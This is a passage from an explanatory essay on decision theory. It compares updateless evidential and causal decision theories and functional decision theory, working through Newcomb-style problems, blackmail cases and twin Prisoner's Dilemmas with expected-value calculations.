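UEDT refuses, and so does UCDT, with the same two figures, because her policy has no effect on whether there are termites. Refusing is cheaper whenever there is any chance that the house is sound, so the argument doesn't depend on the 1% figure. The gap between the policies is far wider in the original version, where a stock-trading AI system like the one in the virus example fears a scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost it $150 million. The letter asks for $100 million. A policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing loses $0.6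 million.

EDT goes wrong here because of what the letter does to the agent's beliefs. Her policy and the termites start out independent, as infested houses are no more likely to belong to people who would pay. But both of them affect whether she gets a letter:

termites → letter ← policy

Learning that an effect has occurred makes its causes evidence about one another, even if they were independent before. Given the letter, "I would pay" implies "no termites". UEDT never conditions on the letter when it ranks policies, so the policy of paying stays independent of the termites and only loses money.

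As on the causal side, neither change is enough alone. If the agent ranks policies but conditions on the letter, she gets the same two figures as EDT. If she ranks acts and ignores the letter, her paying still implies that a letter came, since nobody pays without one, and so that her house is sound. Paying then looks like a loss of $1,000, and not paying like a loss of at least $10,000.

The older repairs to EDT do not solve this case. Ellery Eells's tickle defence, from the 1980s, argued that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing further from her act. Richard Jeffrey proposed that she consider only acts she would still endorse once she was sure of choosing them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays the predictor even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she knows that she is going to pay. The truth of the letter links her act to the termites, and self-knowledge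 does not affect whether the letter is true.

Refusing is uncomfortable for a UEDT agent who opens the letter. She knows for certain that her house has termites and that everybody who got the letter and paid has a sound house, so she has to turn down what looks like the best news available. She can console herself that her policy did not cause the termites and that she got a free warning about them. An ordinary CDT agent also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares find her reasons odd. She believes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean that a predictor who never errs had erred. A UEDT agent with termites would say that if she were a payer, she would not have received the letter.

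Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer a case of their own without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will torture him if it lands tails and free him if it lands heads. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it flashes red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, and he is sure that he decides the same way each time. He sees red. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that they will torture him. If he pays, there are two possibilities. Either the first flash is red and the second is rigged, in which case the chance of torture is still 90%, or the first is green and the second is red, in which case the chance is 50%.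 Since he can't tell which round he is in, his confidence falls somewhere between the two. EDT recommends paying because it lowers his confidence that he will be tortured, even though it has no effect on the coin.

Isaacs and Levinstein present the case as an objection to classic EDT, and they grant that it depends on a disputed view of what people should believe after losing their memory. UEDT avoids the objection even if that view is right. Before the first flash, John's choice of policy gives him no evidence about how a fair coin lands. A policy of paying would cost him $1.09 on average and leave the chance of torture at 50%, so under UEDT he keeps his money.

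### Observed frequencies

An evidential theorist can also claim that UEDT requires less knowledge. Applying UCDT takes a randomised trial of policies or an already trusted causal graph, whereas applying UEDT takes only knowledge of how people with each policy tend to fare. MacDermott and colleagues count this as an advantage over FDT as well. They conclude that UEDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. They think the two theories seem to differ only on problems whose coherence philosophers doubt, such as the smoking lesion.

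In the termite problem, UEDT uses frequencies from a sample that includes everyone who might have received a letter. Suppose there are 10,000 homeowners, of whom half would pay on getting the letter and half would refuse, with 50 infested houses in each half. The payers lose $10,990 on average and the refusers lose $10,000. EDT uses the frequencies among only the people who received letters. An observer who interviewed those people would meet 4,950 payers who had each lost $1,000 and 50 refusers who had each lost $1,000,000.

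It also has to record policies, which are harder to observe than acts. The 50 payers with termites and the 4,950 refusers with sound houses never get a letter, so nothing they do reveals whether they would have paid. With people, the observer would have to rely on what they say about themselves or how they behave in similar situations, but if they were computer programs, she could read their code or run it on a sample letter. UEDT therefore doesn't require installing policies, but it still requires some way to recognise them.

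### Garrabrant and Dai

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sorts decision theories by whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or an algorithm, whether she conditions or intervenes, and whether she updates on what she sees. He considers EDT philosophically correct in the same way as Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities revised by conditioning. CDT seems to him an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. He partially holds the view that updateless EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner who identifies with her algorithm, but he warns that real agents are not ideal reasoners.

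Garrabrant does not spell out the argument behind the comparison with Bayesianism, but it is easy to reconstruct. Conditioning is the accepted way to work out what else is probably true if some claim is true. "I have policy π" is one more claim, so anyone who wants a different kind of supposition for this claim alone needs to justify it.

MacDermott and colleagues think Garrabrant's first question makes no difference to an evidentialist. Her decision here and now is evidence about what similar agents decide, and their decisions are evidence about her. This is why UEDT, like EDT, cooperates with a copy of itself without any special account of how the two are connected.

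Wei Dai's position is harder to establish. In his 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he describes an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has received an input X and must return an output. The world is treated as a program that may call S in several places. For each possible output Y, the mathematical intuition module produces a probability distribution over the ways the world might run, and S returns the output with the highest expected utility under its distribution. S does not update on X in the usual way, and Dai gives an example to show that it does no worse as a result. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and S must state the probability of red before each draw and is scored on accuracy. If S chooses the outputs with the best average score over all possible orders, it gives the same answers as Bayesian updating. It states the proportion of red among the remaining balls,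 which is 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball is red.

This version picks one output for the input that S has actually received. Dai revised it in a 2010 follow-up, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, and the choice now covers all inputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised procedure out as a formula. With his symbols explained, it is:

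EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all the ways E that the world might run.

Here f is a policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition module assigns to E if S implements f. The algorithm finds the f with the highest EU before it receives any input, then looks up each output in f. LessWrong's entry on the theory calls the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1.

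Whether this is UEDT depends on what M is. If M(f, E) is the conditional probability of E given f, the formula is E[U | π]. If it is the probability of E under an intervention on f, the formula is causal or logical-causal. Dai's 2009 post does not settle which is meant. He refers to the "logical consequences" of an output, which sounds causal, but he also calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and leaves the module as a placeholder.

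The later evidence about Dai's view is second-hand. In the exchange, Rob Bensinger quotes Nate Soares, who recalled that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and is holding out for conditioning on a "logically uncertain" distribution. Such a distribution gives probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent has not yet worked out, including the output of her own algorithm. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper, but added that he did not want to put words in Dai's mouth.

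MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai intended his theory to be evidential, but they class it as logical-causal because it seems to disagree with UEDT about the smoking lesion and appears to rely on the same notion of dependence as FDT. They admit that a comparison is difficult while neither theory has a formal definition. Dai seems to favor conditioning, but citing his theory as an endorsement of UEDT would go too far.

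### Policy-evidential decision theory

A theory with a very similar name gives different advice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who acts and observes many times in succession. They found two ways to extend EDT to such an agent. An *action-evidential* agent treats only her next act as evidence about the world. A *policy-evidential* agent treats her whole plan for the future as evidence, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. If h is everything she has done and seen so far, the second agent values a plan roughly by

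E[U | h, π from now on].

She is updateful because she conditions on h. When she has only one act left, her theory is ordinary EDT, so she pays after reading the termite letter. Everitt and colleagues find that, like an EDT agent, she would also decline to look into the opaque box before choosing in Newcomb's problem. A UEDT agent could look without harm, since she would still take only one box after seeing the million.

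Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal agent gets the same probabilities for her next observation whether she intervenes on her next act alone or on all her future acts. This is consistent with the gap between CDT and UCDT, because the interventions are different. Theirs sets the acts one at a time and doesn't change the agent's hidden state, which is what a predictor would have studied. UCDT sets the policy before the predictor looks.

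The two evidential theories also differ in what "having policy π" means. Everitt and colleagues take it to mean that all the agent's acts match π in the course that events actually take. This has an odd consequence. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the agent thinks she has a 1% chance of singing whatever the weather. Her behaviour will match the policy "sing if it rains, keep quiet if it doesn't" with probability 99% if it is dry, but only 1% if it rains. Given that her behaviour matches the policy, the chance of rain is therefore only 1%, so adopting the policy would apparently be strong evidence of dry weather.

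Everitt and colleagues raise this worry and answer that their theory would not prescribe most such plans. It allows only plans that the agent would still want to carry out when the time came, and an agent caught in the rain usually has a better option than singing. UEDT can't use this answer, because it requires her to follow policies that she would by then prefer to abandon. It needs the mechanised graph, where the policy is a separate variable that determines what she would do whether or not it rains. A disposition to sing in the rain is no evidence about whether it will rain, so P(rain | π) stays at 50%.

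### Policies the agent is certain not to have

UEDT inherits EDT's difficulty with options of probability zero. If an agent is certain that she does not have a policy π, E[U | π] is undefined. The problem is most serious for the ideal reasoner Garrabrant has in mind, who knows which theory she follows and can work out what it recommends, so she should be certain of her policy before she has finished evaluating the alternatives. A UEDT agent who began certain that she pays for termite letters would have nothing to compare paying with. UCDT avoids the problem because do(π) removes the factor P(π), so it does not matter whether that factor was zero.

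The obvious reply is that no agent should be so certain of its own choice. Abram Demski mentions in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post whose main proposal he no longer endorses, that it is implausible for an agent to know enough about its choice to rule out an option before choosing. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every act positive probability, though they concede that the model then differs from reality, where the agent's policy is fixed. Such doubt is natural for an algorithm that has not finished computing its output, which is part of the appeal of Dai's logically uncertain distribution. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who discuss an evidential form of FDT along these lines, report that there is no formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement, and "My algorithm outputs *refuse*" is such a statement if the algorithm in fact outputs *pay*.

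A little doubt about what she will do can also mislead an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her and makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have done, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, and she expects to lose $900. EDT therefore tells her to take the $1, which confirms her belief. Choosing a policy instead of an action doesn't prevent this problem. An agent who thinks that only a damaged brain would make her adopt a certain policy will count the damage against that policy.

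Demski's earlier arguments relied on epsilon exploration, in which the agent picks at random on a small fraction of occasions. Every option then keeps some probability, and an unusual choice indicates only that the agent picked at random. But the timing of the random draw matters. Suppose that an agent who nearly always two-boxes explores only after the predictor has left. The predictor will have filled the box for her one time in a hundred, so she observes that one-boxing pays $10,000 on average and two-boxing pays $11,000, and she learns to take both boxes. To learn the values that UEDT is supposed to use, she would have to randomise her policy before the predictor examined her. That amounts to a small randomised trial of policies, so in this situation the evidential theorist needs the same experiment as the causal one.

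Exploration fails altogether in Demski's hardest case, Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The predictor never shows the million to an agent who would take both boxes. However often she explores, "I see the million and take both boxes" has probability zero, so EDT can't assign a value to taking both. Ranking policies helps here because an agent can have the policy of taking both boxes on seeing the million, even though she will then never see it. UEDT values that policy at $1,000 and the policy of taking only one box at $1,000,000.

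## When the two theories maximise different quantities

So far UCDT and UEDT have agreed to the dollar. They give every policy the same value in both Newcomb problems, and neither pays for the termite letter. To see when they stop agreeing, it helps to write their two objectives out as sums. Let x be a complete description of everything in the problem apart from the agent's policy:

UCDT maximises E[U | do(π)] = Σ P(x | do(π)) × U(x).

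UEDT maximises E[U | π] = Σ P(x | π) × U(x).

The utilities are the same in both lines, so any difference must come from the probabilities. The blog post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* calls a theory's method of arriving at these probabilities its "supposition rule". It points out that two people can accept exactly the same causal and statistical model and still use different probabilities when they choose.

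### The condition for agreement

The proof uses the same product of factors as the barometer example. Let R(π, x) be the product of all the factors except the policy's own. If nothing in the graph is upstream of the policy, the policy's own factor is simply P(π), the probability that the agent has it. Then:

P(π, x) = P(π) × R(π, x).

To condition on π, we divide this by P(π):

P(x | π) = R(π, x).

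To intervene on π, we strike out the policy's factor and leave the rest alone:

P(x | do(π)) = R(π, x).

The two distributions are identical, so every policy has the same value under UCDT as under UEDT, whatever the agent's utilities are. The theories therefore recommend the same policies. The proof relies only on MacDermott and colleagues' definitions of a causal graph and the requirement that P(π) is not zero.

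Now suppose that the policy does have causes, and let g stand for the values they take. The policy's factor is then P(π | g). An intervention strikes it out as before, but dividing by P(π) no longer gets rid of it:

P(x | do(π)) = R(π, x).

P(x | π) = R(π, x) × P(π | g) / P(π).

By Bayes' theorem, the extra fraction equals P(g | π) / P(g), which measures how much likelier the background g becomes once the agent learns that she has policy π. Conditioning gives more weight to the backgrounds that tend to produce π, and intervening does not. Averaging over the possible backgrounds gives the exact gap between the two values:

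E[U | π] − E[U | do(π)] = Σ [P(g | π) − P(g)] × E[U | do(π), g], summed over all g.

The gap is zero unless having the policy is evidence about g and g makes a difference to the agent's utility even with her policy held fixed. A nonzero gap therefore requires a common cause, either g itself or something upstream of it, that links her policy to something she cares about.

If the gene affects only her policy, there is no gap between the two quantities. Her expected utility under a given policy is then the same for every g, and the changes in probability add up to zero, so the whole sum is zero. The gap also disappears if she knows g before she chooses her policy, because P(g | π) and P(g) are then both 1. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* used this to argue that updateless CDT and updateless EDT coincide for any agent with access to the internal states that affect its decision. Someone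 replied in the same thread that this was plausible, but doubted that every suitable graph has the structure the argument needs.

This argument requires a causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues also draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow directly from the act to the prediction, which represents a correlation, not a causal effect. Nothing is upstream of the act in that graph, and the probabilities still factorise, but removing a factor no longer gives the effects of an intervention. Omitting a common cause from the graph therefore does not make the two theories agree.

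This also explains why updatelessness removes some disagreements between evidential and causal theorists but not others. Two variables in a causal graph can be correlated because one affects the other, because they share a cause, or because someone has conditioned on an effect of both. Both theories count correlations between a policy and its effects equally. Conditioning on the termite letter is what correlates paying with a sound house, and an updateless agent does not condition on it. UCDT and UEDT can therefore disagree only about correlations that come from common causes.

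### Both Newcomb problems meet the condition

With the payoff left out, the probabilities in the two problems factorise as follows:

Newcomb: P(π) × P(prediction | π) × P(act | π).

Transparent Newcomb: P(π) × P(prediction | π) × P(act | π, prediction).

The policy's own factor is P(π) in both problems because the policy depends on no other variable. In the second line, the agent's act also depends on what she sees the predictor has done. This extra dependence appears only in the factor for her act, which neither updateless theory changes. The proof therefore applies to both problems, and the match between the values in the earlier tables does not depend on the 99% accuracy or the size of the prizes.

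The older dispute between CDT and EDT about the opaque boxes arises because the same condition fails for acts, since the policy affects both the act and the prediction. With half the population leaning each way, EDT valued one-boxing at $990,000 and CDT at $500,000. The formula gives this $490,000 gap if we replace π with the act and g with the policy.

A real agent's policy has causes, such as her parents and teachers, or a programmer. MacDermott and colleagues leave these causes out of the graphs they draw for these problems. The omission is harmless as long as the predictor learns about her only by examining the policy she ends up with, but predictors could work in other ways.

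### A predictor who reads only the agent's origin

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention in a footnote a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the case. Half of all agents have a certain gene, G. Of those who have it, 90% grow up with the policy of one-boxing, and of those who lack it, 10% do. The predictor looks for the gene when the agent is born and looks at nothing else. It fills the opaque box if and only if she has G. The gene is therefore a common cause of her policy and the contents of the box:

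policy ← G → contents

In a group of 1,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Has G, so the box is full | Lacks G, so the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing policy | 450 agents get $1,000,000 | 50 agents get $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing policy | 50 agents get $1,001,000 | 450 agents get $1,000 | $101,000 |

A UEDT agent uses the averages in the last column. If she learns that she is a one-boxer, she becomes 90% confident that she has the gene, and if she learns that she is a two-boxer, her confidence falls to 10%:

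E[U | π = one-box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.

E[U | π = two-box] = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

So she takes one box. Under UCDT, installing a policy in her does nothing to her genes, and the chance of a full box stays at 50% either way:

E[U | do(π = one-box)] = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000.

E[U | do(π = two-box)] = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

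A UCDT agent takes both boxes, however strongly G is correlated with one-boxing. The gap formula shows why UEDT disagrees. UEDT adds $400,000 to the value of one-boxing, because that policy is evidence that the agent has G, and subtracts $400,000 from the value of two-boxing. This far outweighs the $1,000 in the other box. UEDT would still recommend one-boxing with a much weaker correlation, as long as the probability of having G was more than 0.1 percentage points higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers.

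The engineer who installs algorithms would agree with UCDT. By the time he arrives on Monday, the predictor has known about the agent's genes for decades, so he installs the two-boxing algorithm and collects the extra $1,000. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about precommitment. If the agent could have bound herself at any moment after her birth, a causal theorist will still say she should have bound herself to two-box. They add that the causal answer depends in general on the moment of precommitment and on how the predictor works, and their own paper uses an evidential notion of the best policy in advance.

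The advice to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to is therefore incomplete, because causal and evidential theorists may want different commitments. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* acknowledges this and treats the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as a separate matter that an agent must still settle when deciding what to commit to.

A causal theorist has a good reply to anyone who cites the $900,000 in favour of one-boxing. Each column of the table shows that two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers with the same gene status. One-boxers are ahead overall only because more of them have the gene. Similarly, a hospital that takes the worst cases can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even though patients of every kind do better there, and nobody who knew this would choose between the hospitals by their overall rates. In Newcomb's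 problem, two-boxers are also ahead within each group if we split the agents by whether their box is full. But the policy affects whether the box is full, so that split hides part of what the policy does. Splitting by the gene doesn't have this problem, because the policy doesn't affect who has it.

Johannes Treutlein sides with the evidentialists in a closely related case. His paper *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) describes the "Coin Flip Creation" problem, in which an infallible being called Omega tells the agent that it created her after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made her an agent who would one-box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the box empty and made her a two-boxer. Treutlein holds that she should one-box, since everybody who does so finds the million. He also notes that updatelessness seems to make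 no difference, because she cannot influence the coin from an earlier standpoint either. On the formulas above, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 under UEDT, while under UCDT they are again worth $500,000 and $501,000.

One of the post's readers answered with a story about teachers. Suppose that each of several teachers takes in one child made after heads and one made after tails, and raises them both on his favourite decision theory. Every teacher ends up with one rich pupil and one poor one, whichever theory he taught, so it is hard to see how EDT deserves credit for the million. Treutlein replied that if the teachers can really change how the children decide, the correlation with the coin disappears and the problem is a different one, and if they can't, the lessons are irrelevant. He also objected that causal reasoning relies on a case that never occurs, in which an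 agent takes both boxes and finds the million. This is true of the UCDT sum, which gives that case half of the weight when evaluating two-boxing. A UCDT agent includes it because installing a two-boxing policy would not change how the coin landed, not because she predicts that she will see it.

I find a variation on the problem more instructive than either argument. In Treutlein's second version, Omega tosses the coin and creates the agent as before, but then fills the box according to a simulation of her decision. One-boxers still get $1,000,000 and two-boxers still get $1,000. Treutlein finds it odd that the best choice should change when the correlations and payoffs stay the same. It changes under UCDT but not under UEDT, because the agent's policy now causally determines what is in the box, so under UCDT she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

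The gene example can be altered in the same way. If the predictor reads the agent's policy with 90% accuracy instead of reading her genes, an observer's records of policies and payoffs will match the last column of the table. UCDT then assigns the values $900,000 and $101,000 and recommends one box. So an agent can apply UEDT with those records alone, but to apply UCDT she also has to know what the predictor looked at. Whether this is a weakness of UCDT or the whole point of it depends on whether what the predictor looked at should matter to her, and people who share Treutlein's sense of oddness will think it should not.

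Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene", which Treutlein's problem adapts, does not specify how the predictor came to associate the gene with one-boxing. Treutlein reports an objection from Wei Dai that if Omega learned which genes go with which choice by studying agents who reason like the agent in the example above, then by one-boxing such agents would make their own genes count as one-boxing genes. The prediction would then depend indirectly on their reasoning. The example's rule, "fill the box if and only if she has G", therefore has to be fixed without any such study.

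### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

A common cause can also link the agent to another agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing what the other does. The agent's utilities here are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gains her 1 whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma of MacDermott and colleagues, the other player has source code identical to hers. She knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but the only way for her to find out what that policy does is to decide. To keep all the probabilities away from 0 and 1, suppose instead that the match is only 90%. Whichever policy she has, her twin has the same one nine times out of ten. (This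 figure is again only an illustration.)

The match exists because both policies come from the same code:

agent's policy ← shared code → twin's policy

For a UEDT agent, her own policy is strong evidence about her twin's:

E[U | π = cooperate] = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

E[U | π = defect] = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

She cooperates, and she would do so for any match above 75%. A UCDT agent reasons that replacing her own policy would leave the shared code and her twin as they were. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates:

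E[U | do(π = cooperate)] = q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q.

E[U | do(π = defect)] = q × 3 + (1 − q) × 1 = 2q + 1.

She defects, because defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever q is. The two players are in the same position, so they must be equally likely to cooperate, and the 90% match then implies that q is one half. The UCDT values are therefore 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

Choosing a policy instead of an act makes no difference in this game. The agent observes nothing before she moves, so a policy is just a single act, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the same is true of any game in which each player makes one unconditional choice against a twin. UCDT consequently gives the same advice as CDT, and UEDT gives the same advice as EDT. Their verdicts on all three problems are:

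| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| UEDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| UCDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |

The two updateless rows differ only in the last column, the only one where a cause of the agent's policy also affects her payoff. A column for the gene case would show the same split, with EDT and UEDT one-boxing and CDT and UCDT two-boxing. (MacDermott and colleagues write in one sentence that CDT one-boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but this is a slip, since it two-boxes in both their table and their argument.)

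Both disagreements depend on the assumption that the 90% figures remain correct for the agent even after she has taken her own way of reasoning into account. If she knows that she follows UEDT and that UEDT agents one-box whatever their genes, then finding that she has a one-boxing policy gives her no new evidence about G, and the $799,000 advantage disappears. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant says that one has to "cheat" to make updateless versions of EDT and CDT differ, by giving the agent strange beliefs that no ideal Bayesian would have, though he adds that all real agents do have strange beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues build the assumption into their twin problem by stipulating that the agent can find out what her policy does only by deciding.

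If we grant the assumption, a small change to the twin's history is enough to make UCDT cooperate. Suppose that there is no twin on Monday. The engineer installs the agent's policy, and on Tuesday somebody makes a copy of her that ends up with the same policy 90% of the time. On Wednesday the two of them play. The graph is now:

agent's policy → twin's policy

Nothing upstream of the agent's policy affects the twin by any other route, so the condition for agreement holds. Intervening on her policy changes what the copying process has to work with:

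E[U | do(π = cooperate)] = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

E[U | do(π = defect)] = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

These figures are the same as the earlier ones for UEDT, so UCDT now recommends cooperation too. An ordinary CDT agent would still defect, because what she does on Wednesday has no effect on a copy made on Tuesday.

The copy's policy, however, came from the original's, so replacing hers would not change the original's. If she applied UCDT by treating her own policy as the thing to be replaced, it would recommend defecting, just as in the version with shared code. UEDT would recommend cooperating, because her policy is as good evidence about the original's as the original's is about hers. So UCDT can recommend opposite actions to two players who have the same payoffs and the same 90% match, purely because one of them was made from the other.

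All of this assumes that "replacing her policy" means physically changing one agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could instead imagine changing how the shared code compiles wherever it runs. The twin's policy would then be causally downstream of the agent's, even if nobody had copied anything.

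## Whether a copy's choice is an effect of one's own policy

A causal theorist who wants to cooperate with her twin can keep the UCDT formula and widen what counts as an effect. Suppose that two calculators in different rooms both show 56 after somebody enters 7 × 8. Neither has any influence on the other, but both displays depend on the same arithmetical fact. If two players run the same program, their acts likewise depend on a single fact, namely what that program outputs when it receives this game as input:

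agent's act ← output of the program → twin's act

An agent deciding what to do is working out the output of the computation that she and her copy both run, so she might treat that output as what she chooses. On that view, her act and her copy's act are both effects of her choice. This supposed dependence of every instance of a computation on the computation's output is called logical causation.

MacDermott and colleagues draw it as an arrow from the agent's policy to her twin's, because a logical intervention changes how the shared code compiles everywhere, whereas a physical one changes only her own copy. (One could also draw an arrow back from the twin's policy, but they model the game from one player's point of view.) With the same payoffs as before and an exact copy, the formula gives:

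E[U | do(π = cooperate)] = 2.

E[U | do(π = defect)] = 1.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on this kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and to ask which output would lead to the best result. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) call the link between instances of the function "subjunctive dependence".

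MacDermott and colleagues propose defining FDT as UCDT with logical causation. It maximises the same quantity, E[U | do(π)], but on a logical causal graph instead of a physical one. Strictly, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent chooses only her output for the observation she has made, but MacDermott and colleagues have her choose a whole policy for simplicity. The logical and physical graphs are the same in both Newcomb problems, so FDT, like UCDT, one-boxes there because it is updateless, and it needs logical causation only for the twin problem.

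Scott Garrabrant's three questions from the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* separate these ingredients. He treats them as the axes of a cube with eight positions, which the table fills in with MacDermott and colleagues' names:

| The agent thinks of herself as | She reasons | Updating | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical object | Causally | CDT | UCDT |
| A physical object | Evidentially | EDT | UEDT |
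| An algorithm | Causally | Updateful FDT | FDT |
| An algorithm | Evidentially | EDT again | UEDT again |

MacDermott and colleagues count only six theories because they think the last row repeats the second. Updateful FDT cooperates with a twin but takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. Abram Demski says in the exchange that updateful FDT is basically timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010.

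Garrabrant sees FDT as mostly about identifying with an algorithm, an idea he thinks most decision theorists have never seriously considered. Rob Bensinger adds that Yudkowsky and Soares meant to leave open the choice between causal and evidential reasoning, but that their paper didn't make this clear. On that broader understanding, an updateless evidential theory for algorithms would also be a kind of FDT, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' definition covers only the causal kind.

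An agent's policy can have logical effects on people whom replacing it could not physically affect. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives an example. An agent is sure that having a child would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Physical UCDT recommends against it, because replacing only her policy would not change her father's. UEDT recommends having the child if her policy is good evidence about her father's, because it doesn't take her existence as given.

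### How alike two agents have to be

An agent can identify with an algorithm without knowing which other agents are running it. In the exchange, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his candidate would get if he voted for her. Demski gave what he called the EDT answer, which is to ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with Beckstead's.

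One reader of the exchange suggested an example with ten voters and two candidates, Hilary and Obama. With equal probability, either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing Hilary or every voter has a 40% chance. If a voter learns that she will vote for Hilary, she should think that each of the others has a 52% chance of voting for Hilary. If she learns that she will vote for Obama, that chance is 48%. Across the nine other voters, the difference adds up to 0.36 expected votes, so an evidentialist can count her vote for Hilary as worth 1.36 votes. A theorist who counts logical effects first has to say which of the nine, if any, run the same algorithm as she does.

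Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that the answer will usually be nobody. His abbreviations can mislead, because he writes "UCDT" for the version with logical causation, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT. With that version labelled as logical and the notation slightly simplified, his two formulas are:

Logical UCDT: choose the π with the highest Σ P(UCDT(s) = π □→ x) × U(x).

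UEDT: choose the π with the highest Σ P(x | UEDT(s) = π) × U(x).

Here s is the situation the algorithm receives as input, and each sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". Both formulas involve the mathematical statement that a certain algorithm outputs π when given s. Logical UCDT is based on what would happen if the statement were true, and UEDT is based on what to expect given that it is true.

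Kollin thinks of an algorithm as a very large table with an action for every situation. Agents who followed an updateless theory perfectly would all share one table. Real agents have limited computing power, so they estimate expected utilities from random samples or use rules of thumb, and two agents are unlikely to do this in exactly the same way. Their tables will therefore differ somewhere. "My algorithm outputs *cooperate*" and "My twin's algorithm outputs *cooperate*" are then separate mathematical statements, which need separate nodes in the graph. Since each agent is trying to do what the ideal theory recommends, Kollin makes both algorithms effects of it:

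agent's algorithm ← ideal theory → twin's algorithm

He admits that he has no great argument for these arrows and doesn't clearly understand what causation between mathematical statements is. As a rough guide, he suggests that A logically causes B if someone proving things would prove A first and then use it to prove B.

The graph has the same shape as the one for the predictor who reads only the agent's genes. Intervening on her own algorithm's output changes neither the ideal theory nor her twin's algorithm, so she should defect under logical UCDT. Under UEDT, she should cooperate if the two algorithms are similar enough.

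Some invented numbers show how similar they have to be. Suppose that each player does what the ideal theory recommends 95% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The two players then match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. UEDT values the policies as follows:

E[U | π = cooperate] = 0.905 × 2 + 0.095 × 0 = 1.81.

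E[U | π = defect] = 0.095 × 3 + 0.905 × 1 = 1.19.

She cooperates, and would as long as each player followed the ideal theory more than about 85% of the time. Under logical UCDT, the twin has a 50% chance of cooperating whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

Kollin considers the objection that the two players might, by luck, be running exactly the same algorithm. Let r be the probability of this, and let q be the probability that the twin cooperates if they are not:

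E[U | do(π = cooperate)] = r × 2 + (1 − r) × 2q.

E[U | do(π = defect)] = r × 1 + (1 − r) × (2q + 1).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2r − 1, so logical UCDT recommends cooperating only if an exact match is more likely than not. Kollin replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference breaks the link, so r will be far too small.

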